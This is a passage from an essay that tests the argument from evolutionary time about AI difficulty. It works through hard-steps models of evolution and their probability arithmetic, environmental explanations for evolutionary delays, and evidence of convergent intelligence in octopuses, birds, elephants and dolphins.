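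The estimate is loose because the leftover time varies so much. If there are *n* hard steps, the share of successful planets that finish by time *t* in a window of length *T* is (*t*/*T*)^*n*. Suppose a planet has used 4.4 billion years of a 5.5-billion-year window, leaving 1.1 billion. With seven hard steps, the share that finish this early is 0.8⁷, or 21%, a figure that Shulman and Bostrom take from Hanson. That is not surprisingly low, so seven steps are quite possible. With 100 hard steps, the share would be about 2 in 10 billion. The model therefore rules out a history with hundreds of hard steps.

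A defender of the argument from evolutionary time can point out that, outside a few hard steps, ordinary evolution would have been enough to produce roughly the progress we see on Earth, so we don't need to explain that progress by the fact that we are here to observe it. For example, the many small changes that turned early mammals into apes could not all have been hard steps.

Carter lists six candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, cyanobacteria (bacteria that make oxygen by photosynthesis), complex cells, sexual reproduction, large multicellular animals, and human civilisation. The intervals between the middle ones range from about 0.6 to 1.3 billion years. These intervals fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it, because the model allows such uneven spacing that many other lists of important events would fit too.

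Engineers can skip most of the steps on this list, such as cells and sex, so those steps could have been extremely unlikely without making AI any harder. Only the last wait on Carter's list falls within the history of animals, and it covers everything from the first large animals to people. It therefore doesn't separate the evolution of perception and movement from the evolution of reasoning, which is the division Brooks and Moravec wanted.

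### Two hard steps since the chimpanzee split

The model is more informative about the last six million years. If there were four hard steps in 5.2 billion years, the wait for each step has the same distribution. The chance that the last two steps fell within six million years of each other is therefore the same as the chance that the first step took six million years or less, which is easier to calculate.

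In successful histories, the four hard steps are like points placed at random along a line 5.2 billion years long. The first wait is longer than six million years only if all four points fall after the first six million years. Each point does so with probability 1 − 0.006/5.2, or about 0.99885, so all four do with probability 0.99885⁴, or about 0.9954. The chance of a first wait shorter than six million years is therefore about 0.46%. With 12 hard steps, it would still be only 1.4%.

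Two hard steps are therefore unlikely to have occurred since our line split from the chimpanzees, as Shulman and Bostrom also conclude. They suggest that this may narrow down where the difficulties of AI engineering lie. Hanson went further, writing that the model "strongly suggests" at most one hard step in the last 100 million years. His claim is less secure, because at the average spacing of 300 million years that he favoured, about 28% of waits between hard steps would be shorter than 100 million years.

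Disasters and dead ends weaken the calculation. Snyder-Beattie (2022) finds that they can make hard steps happen quickly or in clusters. If animals ready for the last step survived for only 20 million years on average before a catastrophe or a competitor wiped them out, successful histories would be those in which the last step came soon after the one before it. The chance of a gap under six million years would then rise from 0.46% to about 26%. Shulman and Bostrom think this effect would be much smaller at plausible rates of catastrophe, because long quiet periods give evolution more time to succeed and so account for more of the successes. The difference between these views depends on how easily an ability disappears once it has evolved, since losing one species matters less if hundreds of its relatives have the same ability.

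The calculation does not rule out one hard step since the split six million years ago, or limit how hard that step could have been. Someone picking a lock that usually takes a million years to open might succeed in the last five seconds of the attempt, after trying for much longer. Similarly, a rare change in the human line two million years ago could have ended a wait that began long before there were any apes. The step would have happened within those six million years, but its difficulty depends on how long evolution would usually take to produce it.

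Hanson describes two ways the last hard step could have come long before the conspicuous changes it made possible. Brains have grown fairly steadily relative to bodies in both mammals and birds since the dinosaurs went extinct 65 million years ago. If the last hard step was whatever made large brains possible, it probably happened before mammals and birds separated, about 300 million years ago, and later evolution would have been using a potential that was already there. Alternatively, the last hard step may have given mammals, but not birds, the potential for language, which no species used until brains had grown large enough.

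### The case from an early arrival

The best defence of the timing premise is that human intelligence evolved early in the time available for it. Suppose the step to human intelligence became possible 100 million years ago, around the time of our last common ancestor with dolphins and elephants, and would have stayed possible for another billion years from now. An easy step would probably happen early in those 1,100 million years, whereas a hard step, if it happened at all, would be equally likely to happen at any point. The step happened within the first 100 million years, which is more likely if it was easy.

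The size of this effect is simple to calculate. Call the elapsed time *t* and the whole period *W*. For a hard step that succeeds, the chance of arriving in any particular million years is 1/*W*, or 1 in 1,100. For an easy step with an average wait of *m* million years, the chance of arriving in the million years around time *t* is about (1/*m*)e^(−*t*/*m*). This is greatest when *m* equals *t*, where it comes to 1/(e*t*), or about 1 in 272. (The number e is about 2.718.) Dividing one chance by the other gives the odds in favour of an easy step:

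*W*/(e × *t*) = 1,100/(2.718 × 100) ≈ 4.

The timing is therefore modest evidence for an easy step, favouring it by at most about 4 to 1. The same formula gave the factor of seven for the early origin of life in Brewer and colleagues' model. Someone who had thought an easy step and a hard step equally likely would raise the probability of an easy step to at most about 80%. Someone who had thought a hard step 100 times more likely would still think it at least about 25 times more likely.

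Four to 1 is a maximum because it uses the average wait that best fits the result. If we assume only that an easy step's average wait is between a million and a billion years, with each power of ten equally likely, the odds are about 1.5 to 1. A defender might instead treat the human step as a gradual process with a fairly predictable length. If that theory predicted that people would appear within the first 100 million years, with every date equally likely, the odds would be 11 to 1. The prediction would need a basis other than the date when people did appear.

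Measuring from the chimpanzee split makes the case look much stronger. With *t* at six million years and *W* at 1,006 million, the formula gives about 60 to 1. But there is no evidence that the step first became possible at that split. We single it out because chimpanzees are our closest living relatives, and that depends partly on which other species happened to go extinct.

| Clock starts at our split from | Million years ago | Largest odds in favour of an easy step |
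|---|---|---|
| Neanderthals | about 0.6 | 600 to 1 |
| Chimpanzees | about 6 | 60 to 1 |
| African and Asian monkeys | about 28 | 14 to 1 |
| Dolphins and elephants | about 100 | 4 to 1 |
| Birds | about 300 | 1.6 to 1 |

If Neanderthals had survived and lacked some ability that we have, someone using the same method would count from 600,000 years ago and get odds of 600 to 1. If every other ape had died out, our closest living relatives would be monkeys and the odds would be 14 to 1. Our ancestors' history could be the same in both cases. We can learn more about what a related species can do if it survives, but its survival doesn't change how hard it was for our ancestors to become intelligent.

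The interval should be measured from when the last prerequisite was in place, but nobody knows when that was. A defender could argue for a recent date, perhaps because the step needed hands that were free for making tools and so became possible only after our ancestors began to walk upright. A later start makes the remaining step look easier, but it leaves out more of the preparation, as the replays of Lenski's bacteria did. If apes that walked upright and used their hands were themselves very unlikely to evolve, the last part could be easy even though the whole distance from a typical mammal was hard. Animal-level AI corresponds to that typical mammal rather than to a nearly human ape.

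The odds also depend on when the opportunity would have ended. If some natural event would have wiped out large land animals 100 million years from now, people arrived halfway through a period of 200 million years. Our arrival date would then be no more likely if the step was easy than if it was hard.

This is all compatible with Carter's argument that intelligence arrived late. Human civilisation appeared after about four-fifths of Earth's habitable window, which suggests that there were hard steps somewhere along the way. It may also have appeared soon after large-brained mammals, which suggests, more weakly, that the last step was not a hard one. Both observations fit best with a history in which the hard steps came early and the later ones were easier. In that case, Brooks would be right that the step from animals to people was short, but the hard steps before it might have had nothing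 to do with perception or movement.

### How much depends on the starting assumptions

Carter's model estimates the number of hard steps but not how hard they were. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues instead chose the steps in advance and used their dates to estimate how long each would take on average. *A Lonely Universe*, a commentary on their work in *Inference*, introduces the method with a thought experiment in which a researcher gives crows a set of puzzles of unknown difficulty.

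Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered up to four transitions: the origin of life about 3.8 billion years ago, complex cells 1.8 billion years ago, sexual reproduction 1.2 billion years ago, and human intelligence at about the present. Their model starts 4.2 billion years ago and allows 5.2 billion years for the transitions. Each transition can happen only after the one before it, and then has a constant chance of happening per unit of time.

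For any set of average waits, the model gives the probability of the dates in the fossil record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues divide this by the probability that all the transitions would happen within the window, because we could not have observed a history in which they did not. As the average waits become longer, both probabilities fall towards zero, but their ratio levels off at *n*!/*T*^*n*, where *n* is the number of transitions, *T* is the length of the window and *n*! means 1 × 2 × … × *n*. The difficulties cancel out in the same way in the lock example. The fossil dates are therefore strong evidence against very short average waits, but they cannot be used to distinguish a wait of a trillion years from one of a trillion trillion.

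A calculation like this also needs a prior, meaning the probabilities assigned before looking at the dates. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used a log-uniform prior, which gives each tenfold range the same probability, so an average wait between 1 and 10 billion years is as likely as one between 10 and 100 billion. They let the average range from 10⁻¹⁴ billion years, about the time fast-growing bacteria take to double, to 10¹⁰ billion years.

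The table gives the probability, before and after using the fossil dates, that an Earth-like planet's chance of completing every transition in time is above a given threshold.

| Transitions included | Better than 1 in 100 | Better than 1 in 10¹² | Better than 1 in 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and intelligence, before | 42% | 66% | 94% |
| Life and intelligence, after | 2.6% | 25% | 68% |
| Adding complex cells, before | 27% | 51% | 84% |
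| Adding complex cells, after | 0.22% | 5.9% | 30% |
| Adding sex as well, before | 18% | 39% | 71% |
| Adding sex as well, after | 0.03% | 1.4% | 11% |

When the model includes all four transitions, the probability that intelligent life has at least a 1% chance of evolving on a planet like ours falls from 18% to 0.03%. The model gives an 89% probability that the chance is 1 in 10²⁴ or lower. By the paper's rough star counts, a chance of 1 in 10²⁴ would mean about one civilisation in the observable universe. According to the paper, the Self-Indication Assumption would undermine this result because it favours hypotheses with more observers.

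The final probabilities depend heavily on the longest average wait the prior allows. The prior covers 24 powers of ten, and about nine of them are longer than the habitable window. The fossil dates rule out most of the short waits but almost none of the long ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated that to get even a 10% probability that intelligent life has better than a one in ten chance of evolving, they would have to lower the longest average wait to about 1,300 billion years with two transitions, 40 billion with three and 16 billion with four. To get a 50% probability with four transitions, they would have to lower it to about 4 billion years, which is shorter than the habitable window.

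They consider such limits unrealistically strict, and give an example from chemistry to show how long a blind search can take. A chain of 300 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, can fold into more than 10²⁸⁵ shapes. Trying them at random would take far longer than the age of the universe. Real proteins usually fold in seconds, because evolution has selected chains in which the forces between the parts guide the folding. Before life began, there was no selection to produce such chains.

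This is a good reason to take extremely long waits seriously for the origin of life, but a weaker one for human intelligence, which came after billions of years of natural selection. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about whether selection shaped language gradually, as it did the eye, or language arose suddenly as a by-product of something else. If selection shaped it gradually, evolution may not have had to find it by blind search. Using a single prior for all four transitions assumes we understand the evolution of apes into people no better than the origin of life.

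Other evidence could change the result even if the prior stayed the same. Convergent evolution rules out enormously long average waits. Multicellular life seems to have evolved more than 40 times, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues do not regard it as extremely rare. Evidence that a transition happened much earlier would help less, since even finding complex cells from 3 billion years ago would leave average waits of over 1,000 billion years possible.

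Astronomers can also test the model on other stars. Red dwarfs, small dim stars that are far more common than stars like the Sun, can burn for about a trillion years, roughly 200 times as long as Earth's window. If their planets were as suitable for life as ours, two hard steps would be about 200² times as likely to happen there, and four would be 200⁴ times as likely. Nearly all observers would then live around red dwarfs. Since we do not, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that something makes those planets at least 10,000 times less suitable for complex life. Flares or extreme temperatures might make them that unsuitable, and astronomers can investigate both.

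For the argument from evolutionary time, the last transition, to intelligence, matters most, and the result again depends on the starting point. With all four transitions included, the model counts the wait for intelligence from the evolution of sex, 1.2 billion years ago, which makes the wait look long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that only a very quick transition, taking tens of millions of years, could rule out extremely long average waits. A wait of six million years would be short enough, if it had really begun at the split from chimpanzees.

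Applying their prior to the human step alone shows how much this matters. The step counts as easy if its average wait is shorter than the time available, and we assume as before that a billion years remain. The probability that the step was easy then depends on when it became possible and on the longest average wait the prior allows.

| Step became possible | Longest average wait: 10¹⁹ years | Longest average wait: 10¹² years |
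|---|---|---|
| 100 million years ago | 31% | 59% |
| 6 million years ago | 88% | 96% |

The longest wait in the first column is the one Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used, and the second is ten million times shorter. That change alone nearly doubles the probability of an easy step with an early start, but it hardly matters with a late start, because six million years is such a small part of the time available. We cannot tell from fossil dates when the step became possible, because that depends on what our ancestors' brains and bodies could already do.

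## Were the long delays due to chance or to the environment?

The environment also affects when a step becomes possible. Large animals need oxygen to burn their food, and for roughly the first half of Earth's history the air held almost none. If a step could not happen until oxygen rose, the delay reflects the planet's chemistry more than the step's difficulty. Carter dismissed explanations of this kind in 1983 because he found it "hard to think of any particular reason" for a long delay.

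In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) propose that there may have been no hard steps. On their account, each major transition became possible only after conditions on Earth's surface had changed, and humans appeared late because the planet became habitable for them late. They present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and don't claim to have refuted it.

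### Five steps and what they needed

Mills and colleagues compared eight published lists of hard steps and chose the five most common entries as their candidates. The table lists each candidate with conditions it may have needed. The dates are for the oldest firm evidence, so the steps may be older. Oxygen levels are percentages of today's level.

| Candidate step | Oldest firm evidence (years ago) | Conditions it may have needed | When Earth met them (years ago) |
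|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | about 3.4 billion | Oceans, and an end to sterilising meteorite impacts | between 4.5 and 3.9 billion |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | about 2.4 billion | Seas below about 70°C, or more land and fresh water | disputed |
| Eukaryotes (organisms with complex cells) | 1.65 or 1.05 billion | Oxygen at 0.001–0.4% | by about 2.2 billion |
| Animals | about 0.6 billion | Oxygen at 0.1–1% | disputed |
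| Humans | about 300,000 | Oxygen at 53–59% | about 400 million |

The older date for eukaryotes is the age of fossils that resemble them, and the younger date is the age of the first fossils that clearly belong to the living group. The oxygen level for humans comes from the highest places where people live permanently.

Oxygen explains only part of this timetable. It cannot explain the first two delays, since photosynthesis supplied the oxygen. Eukaryotes appear in the record at least half a billion years after the air held enough oxygen for them. Estimates of ancient oxygen differ so much that the air may have held enough for animals hundreds of millions of years before they appeared, or only shortly before.

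An experiment that Mills and colleagues describe suggests that a little oxygen may be worse than none. Clusters of yeast cells evolved to be much larger with no oxygen or with 72% of today's level, but hardly grew at 27%. The result may not apply to the ancestors of animals, because they probably had whip-like hairs that could move water through a colony.

Humans appeared about 400 million years after the air became breathable. If it stays breathable for another billion years, they appeared 400 million years into a period of 1,400 million. The formula for an early arrival then gives odds of at most 1,400/(2.718 × 400), or about 1.3 to 1, in favour of an easy step over a hard one. So if oxygen was the last thing our ancestors needed, humans did not appear early enough to suggest that the final step was easy.

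Mills and colleagues expect that several conditions acted together, and they mention nutrients, ozone, temperature and the total growth of plants and algae. If humans needed a condition that arose only recently, the delay would be shorter than 400 million years. But they date only two human requirements, enough oxygen to breathe and enough for fire, which needs about 88% of today's level. The air probably reached both levels at about the same time.

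Their account also requires the environmental changes to have been likely. They argue that oxygen was bound to build up once photosynthesis was producing it, though this may have taken anywhere from about 100,000 years to hundreds of millions of years. If oxygen rose by luck, there would still be hard steps, but they would be geological rather than biological.

### How a likely step can look unique

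Writers on hard steps usually choose events that seem to have happened only once, and take this as a sign that the events were improbable. Mills and colleagues describe three other reasons a step might look unique.

Extinction can hide the fact that a step happened more than once. Plants and algae descend from a cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium over a billion years ago. Biologists thought this had happened only once until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing between 90 and 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not know that the step had happened twice.

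Competition can have the same effect. The first bacteria to release oxygen by photosynthesis may have filled the available habitats so well that later, less efficient versions never became established. Third, a successful group can destroy the conditions that allowed it to arise. Life began without oxygen in the air, and by producing oxygen it may have made a second origin of life impossible.

These examples weaken the inference that a step was improbable because it happened only once. They don't show that any of the five steps was easy, because a very improbable step would also have happened only once. Some of the proposals are also disputed. The biologists Booth and Doolittle, for instance, think it "ecologically naive" to suppose that modern eukaryotes drove all their near relatives to extinction.

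### How much the even spacing proves

The gaps between the five candidates average 0.84 billion years, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 billion depending on the date used for eukaryotes. The shortest gap is 0.5 to 0.6 billion years and the longest is 1.1 to 1.4 billion. Mills and colleagues accept that this fairly even spacing makes the hard-steps model more plausible. The model predicts equal waits on average, whereas there is no obvious reason for environmental changes to come at regular intervals.

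This was one of three objections Hanson raised in his reply on Overcoming Bias. He granted that any single step might have had to wait for oxygen or something similar, since nobody knows enough to rule it out. But he thought that waiting for conditions doesn't explain the even spacing of the steps, the similarity between the typical gap and the billion or so years Earth has left, or the apparent absence of other civilisations.

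The spacing is weaker evidence than it looks, because the gaps in any one history should usually be quite uneven. If chance alone set four gaps, the longest would be at most three times the shortest in only about 10% of successful histories, and at most twice the shortest in about 3%. The gaps that Mills and colleagues report differ by a factor of two to three, so they are more even than we would expect from chance alone.

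The way the steps were chosen may explain some of their even spacing. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, says that candidates should be well spaced and discounts events that crowd together. Steps chosen that way will look evenly spaced. *On the Origin and Evolution of Life in the Galaxy* (2011) found that a different list of seven proposed steps fit the model poorly, because the first three were much closer together in time than the rest.

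Hanson's point about the time remaining is harder to answer. Mills and colleagues can explain why people appeared late in Earth's history, but not why the gaps between earlier steps are about as long as the time left before the Sun makes Earth too hot. Hanson says this match would be a remarkable coincidence unless there were hard steps. How remarkable it would be depends on how long the environmental changes might have taken on other planets like ours, which nobody knows.

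The third objection starts from Hanson's estimate that a civilisation visible across great distances appears only about once per million galaxies. If every step leading to humans were likely, something else would have to stop nearly all civilisations from expanding. Mills and colleagues reply that most scientists who look for alien signals do not find the silence puzzling, because they have searched so little of the sky. The limited search explains the lack of signals better than the lack of visitors, since even slow ships could cross our galaxy in about 1% of its age.

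Even if the sky really is empty of alien civilizations, the reason may not be that evolution usually takes too long. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), which Hanson wrote with three colleagues, includes try-once steps in the hard-steps model. A planet gets only one chance at each of these steps, and they do not change the expected timing of the others. For example, if a planet started with the right chemistry, the expected dates of its later history would be the same whether the chance of that start had been one in a billion or one in two.

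### Combining chance with delay

Chance and the environment could both have caused delays, and Watson modifies the hard-steps model to allow for this. He thinks photosynthesis and eukaryotes were probably hard steps, and that each began a slow transformation of the planet. Oxygen took about half a billion years to build up after photosynthesis evolved. Eukaryotes then took more than a billion years to diversify, spread onto land and alter the climate. In Watson's model, the next hard step cannot happen during these periods.

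Watson takes Earth's habitable window as 5.7 billion years and puts people four-fifths of the way through it, which leaves 1.14 billion. In the original model, the time left after *n* hard steps averages 1/(*n* + 1) of the window. Since 5.7/1.14 = 5, the best fit is four hard steps. If the environment caused 1.5 billion years of delay, 4.2 billion are left for chance. Since 4.2/1.14 is about 3.7, the best fit falls to between two and three. Every further 1.14 billion years of delay lowers the estimate by one more step.

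The appearance of people is one of the remaining steps in Watson's model. He counts it as unlikely because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested how a late rise in oxygen would affect their own estimates. They assumed that land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen approached modern levels, which they dated to 800 million years ago, and that intelligence could not evolve until land vertebrates appeared 340 million years ago. Both transitions then appear to have taken less time, so their estimated rates rise. But the model still gives a probability of over 60% that intelligent life had less than a 1 in 10¹² chance of evolving. That probability was 75% when the two transitions were life and intelligence and the model made no allowance for oxygen.

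Late oxygen makes so little difference because waits of 460 and 340 million years are still a large part of the time available. The result also depends on the same prior as before. The test therefore shows that extreme luck is still possible if oxygen came late, but not that it was needed.

The case against a hard step is strongest for the origin of life. Kipping's odds of about 13 to 1 in favour of a rapid origin depend little on how long Earth stays habitable. They rise to 15 to 1 if the biosphere lasts twice as long from now as he assumes, and they never fall below 11 to 1 for any lifespan. The odds are about 9 to 1 if life began on Mars and travelled here, and just under 9 to 1 if the estimate uses evidence from carbon isotopes instead of the early date for the last common ancestor of all living things. If Kipping is right, the origin of life was probably not a hard step, but that has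 no bearing on whether the later steps were hard.

Mills and colleagues agree with Watson that telescopes could help decide between their accounts. If there are no hard steps, older Earth-like planets should commonly have oxygen in their air. If photosynthesis was a hard step, many planets might have microbes but almost none would have abundant oxygen. Watson warns that oxygen can form without life, so astronomers should look for it together with a gas such as methane, which oxygen would destroy unless something kept replacing it. Mills and colleagues also want researchers to work out what conditions each step needed and when Earth first met them. We would learn a good deal about photosynthesis from finding many planets with oxygen, but very little about the step from apes to people.

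### When danger shortens the wait

Catastrophes can cause delays, but they can also make hard steps look quick. In one version of the model in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022), life must complete six hard steps, and a catastrophe sends it back to the beginning unless it has already become hardy. With about 100 catastrophes per planetary lifetime, or one every 50 million years or so on Earth, the early steps in successful histories come very close together, because life that took longer over them was wiped out. The later steps are spread out as if there had been only four steps in all.

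If complex life is more fragile than simple life, the intervals between hard steps should also get shorter towards the present. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall suggest that this could be why so much happened in the last 550 million years, including the spread of animals, the move onto land, larger brains and language. Several of these could then have been hard steps, even though they came close together. A short interval might therefore reflect how dangerous the world was for creatures at that stage rather than how easy the next step was.

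They also considered whether catastrophes alone could explain why intelligence took so long. They assumed that each of five steps would take a tenth of the planet's lifetime on average, so about 97% of planets would complete all five without catastrophes. Bursts of radiation from space that became rarer over time could have delayed life on land. But such bursts would do much less harm in deep water, where eukaryotes still took over a billion years to appear. The fossils also don't show land vertebrates evolving early and being wiped out repeatedly.

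### What an engineer could infer from the delays

If the environment caused a long delay, the delay is poor evidence that a design was hard to find, because engineers don't have to wait for oxygen to build up. Brooks's chronology has about three billion years between the first cells and the first fish. For at least 1.3 billion of those years, the air probably held too little oxygen for any animal to live. Eyes and legs could not have been evolving during that time, so it should not count as evidence that perception and movement are hard to engineer.

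The same reasoning weakens the opposite conclusion, that human-level intelligence must be hard because it appeared so late. If people could not have lived before 400 million years ago, most of Earth's history provides no evidence about how hard they were to evolve.

If chance caused the delays, the dates are no more useful for comparing hard steps, because steps of very different difficulty have the same average wait. Watson's mixture does not support the timing premise either. It attributes the long early intervals partly to luck and partly to geology, and it treats the human step as a hard one, so we could not infer that step's difficulty from its short duration.

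Watson mentions another account under which the premise would survive. Evolution may have needed a very large number of innovations, each of which took some time and led predictably to the next. Time would then be a fair measure of the amount of evolutionary work, and it would matter that nervous systems have existed for 600 million years and the human line for only six million. But such a series has a fairly predictable total length, which could have been 400 million years or 400 billion. The account therefore doesn't explain why the total is close to the Sun's lifetime, which is the coincidence that Carter wanted to explain.

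A defender can avoid most of this difficulty by applying the account only to animals. Luck and oxygen could explain the first three billion years, while the progress from early vertebrates to apes could have come from many ordinary improvements. This would give the timing premise the comparison it needs, provided that the last six million years also consisted of ordinary improvements and not a rare event. If this account is right, other lineages that began with similar brains and faced similar demands should have made comparable progress in the same time, which biologists can check in living animals.

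## What other intelligent animals show

Several lineages besides ours have produced clever animals, including octopuses, crows, parrots, elephants and dolphins.

Other intelligent animals are better evidence than our ancestors of how easily an ability evolves, because our own existence did not guarantee that any of them would evolve. Suppose that on a planet like ours, an ability evolves from some starting point an average of μ times outside our own line. If μ is 0.01, the chance of at least one other case is about 1%, and the chance of at least three is about 1 in 6 million. If μ is 3, those chances are 95% and 58%. Finding at least one other case therefore favours μ = 3 over μ = 0.01 by about 95 to 1, and finding at least three favours it by more than 3 million to 1. The early arrival of people gave odds of at most 4 to 1 when measured from our split with dolphins and elephants.

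These odds assume that the cases are independent, which depends on the starting point.

| Lineage | Last common ancestor with us | What that ancestor already had |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | at least 560 million years ago | A very simple nervous system in a tiny worm-like body |
| Crows and parrots | about 300 million years ago | A backbone, good eyes and a small brain |
| Elephants and dolphins | about 100 million years ago | A small mammalian brain with a layered cortex |

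Crows, elephants and apes count as three separate cases of any ability that evolved after their ancestors separated, but as only one case of any ability that early vertebrates already had. For those older abilities, the octopus is the second case.

### Octopuses

An octopus has about 500 million neurons, roughly as many as a rabbit, and most of them are in its arms. Shulman and Bostrom note that it has more nervous tissue for its body size than a fish or a reptile.

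In 1992 Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto reported that octopuses could learn by watching each other. They trained some octopuses to attack either a red ball or a white one, and let untrained octopuses watch four times. When the watchers were then left alone with both balls, they mostly attacked the one they had seen attacked, and still did so five days later. The watchers learned faster than the octopuses they had watched. However, seeing an attack may have just drawn their attention to one ball, which would require much less understanding than imitation. In 2000 Jean Boal and colleagues found that cuttlefish, close relatives of octopuses, got better at catching crabs with experience, but that watching other cuttlefish did not explain the improvement.

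There is evidence that octopuses use tools in the wild. During more than 500 hours of diving in Indonesia, Julian Finn and colleagues saw octopuses carry coconut shell halves for up to 20 metres, then hide inside them. Carrying a shell burdens the octopus and has no immediate benefit, so it looks like preparation for later. It could also be an inherited routine, like a hermit crab moving into an empty shell.

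Even on a cautious reading of the evidence, octopuses learn quickly and behave flexibly, and their brains share almost no anatomy with ours. Coombs and Trestman (2025), in *Multi-trait convergent trends in the evolution of brains and cognition*, conclude that complex brains evolved three separate times, in vertebrates, in octopuses and their relatives, and in the group that includes insects. They link all three to traits that animals use to guide movement by sight. This fits Brooks's view that intelligence grows out of perception and action, at least in animals.

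### Crows and parrots

In a famous 2002 experiment, Alex Weir and colleagues gave Betty, a New Caledonian crow at Oxford, a straight piece of wire and a small bucket of food at the bottom of a vertical tube. Without being trained to bend wire, she bent it into a hook and pulled up the bucket in nine out of ten trials. Many people took this as evidence that she understood how hooks work. In 2016 Christian Rutz and colleagues reported that wild crows of the same species often bend their stick tools in a similar way. Betty may therefore have applied a natural habit to a new material, which is still impressive but requires less reasoning.

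In 2017, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath tested planning in five ravens. The ravens learned that a particular tool opened a box of food. The researchers took the box away, later let the ravens choose one object from a tray, and brought the box back after a delay of up to 17 hours. The ravens usually chose the tool and kept it until they could use it. A year later, Johan Lind showed that a computer model using only associative learning could produce similar results. Because the tool had led to food in training, the ravens may have come to value it in itself and chosen it without imagining the future.

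Pika and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, gave eight hand-raised ravens a broad set of tests adapted from one designed for primates. By four months of age, the ravens did about as well as adult chimpanzees and orangutans on tasks involving quantities, causes and communication, but worse on spatial ones. The sample was small, and being raised by people made it unusual.

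Other researchers have failed to reproduce some results. In 2008 Helmut Prior and colleagues put coloured stickers on five magpies in places the birds could see only in a mirror, and two tried to remove them. Manuel Soler and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 and found no evidence that magpies recognise themselves.

Parrots, whose ancestors separated from those of crows more than 50 million years ago, are also good at solving mechanical problems. Alice Auersperg and colleagues showed ten Goffin's cockatoos a nut behind a door with five different locks, each of which blocked the next. One bird opened all five in less than two hours without help. Others succeeded after watching a companion or practising on the locks one at a time. When the researchers later removed or rearranged locks, birds that had mastered the box usually adjusted instead of repeating the old sequence. The birds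 probably found the solution by exploring and noticing when a lock gave way, rather than by foreseeing it, but they learned more than a fixed series of movements.

### Elephants and dolphins

In 2011 Joshua Plotnik and colleagues tested cooperation in Asian elephants in Thailand. Two elephants had to pull the two ends of a single rope to bring a table of food within reach. If one pulled alone, the rope slid out and neither could get the food. Elephants learned to wait up to 45 seconds for a partner. They also tended to give up when the partner could not reach its end of the rope, which suggests they had learned more than to pull when another elephant was beside them. One young female got the food with less effort by standing on her end of the rope while her partner pulled.

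Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that ranks elephants with the great apes, partly because elephants can pass the mirror test. The mirror-test evidence is thin, because when Plotnik, Frans de Waal and Diana Reiss marked three elephants at the Bronx Zoo in 2006, only one repeatedly touched the mark she could see in the mirror.

Louis Herman and colleagues reported in 1984 that they had taught two dolphins artificial languages, one made of gestures and the other of sounds. The dolphins obeyed commands of up to five words, including new combinations. The same signs could mean "take the hoop to the pipe" or "take the pipe to the hoop", depending on their order. Herman thought the dolphins understood the grammar of the commands. Ronald Schusterman then taught a sea lion to obey similar commands, and argued that both species could be following simple learned rules about which sign came first.

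Across these lineages, simpler explanations have weakened claims about insight, foresight and grammar more than claims about flexible learning. The argument from repeated invention depends only on flexible learning, because animal-level AI does not require insight or grammar.

### Many neurons in a small head

A raven's brain weighs about 15 grams, which once made its abilities hard to explain. Olkowicz and colleagues (2016), in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, found that parrots and songbirds (which include crows) have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. They examined 28 species and counted up to 3.14 billion neurons in parrots and 2.17 billion in songbirds, according to Lewis (2016) in *Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons*. Crows and parrots also have an unusually large share of their neurons in the pallium, the outer part of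 the forebrain, which in mammals includes the cortex.

The total number of neurons does not fully explain crow intelligence, however. Ströckens, Neves and colleagues (2022), in *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species*, compared three kinds of crow with pigeons, chickens and ostriches. They turned brain tissue into a liquid and counted the stained nuclei in small samples. An ostrich's forebrain weighed about three times as much as a crow's, and the two birds had broadly comparable numbers of neurons in the pallium, with 200 million per side in the ostrich and just over 300 million in the crow. But crows had twice as many neurons in two regions that combine information, the mesopallium and nidopallium. Ströckens and colleagues think these regions make crows clever. The study covered only six species, three of them closely related, so other differences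 between crows and ostriches could also explain crows' intelligence.

Large mammals also show why total neuron counts can be misleading. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. Its cortex has fewer than 6 billion, compared with about 16 billion in ours. By a 2014 count, the long-finned pilot whale, a member of the dolphin family, has 37 billion neurons in its cortex, roughly twice the human number, yet pilot whales have no technology. Having many neurons may be necessary for human-level intelligence, but it does not seem to be enough.

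### Separate circuits, shared parts

Three papers in *Science* in February 2025 examined whether birds and mammals inherited their advanced forebrain circuits from their common ancestor or evolved them separately. In both groups, the forebrain processes sights and sounds with a chain of three types of neuron. The first receives the signal, the second combines it with other signals, and the third sends the result elsewhere in the brain.

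Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, traced how these chains form in embryos. They marked newly formed neurons in chicks at different ages and tracked where they ended up. In a chick's main visual circuit, the neurons that receive the signal form first, whereas in a mouse other neurons form before them. The two circuits also grow from different regions of the embryonic forebrain. Geckos have one circuit that forms like a mouse's and another that forms like a chick's. The researchers concluded that birds and mammals evolved their circuits separately, under similar demands.

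In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, one of the researchers, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats. The comparison is apt, but it also limits what the result shows, because birds and bats evolved wings separately by modifying a front limb that their common ancestor already had.

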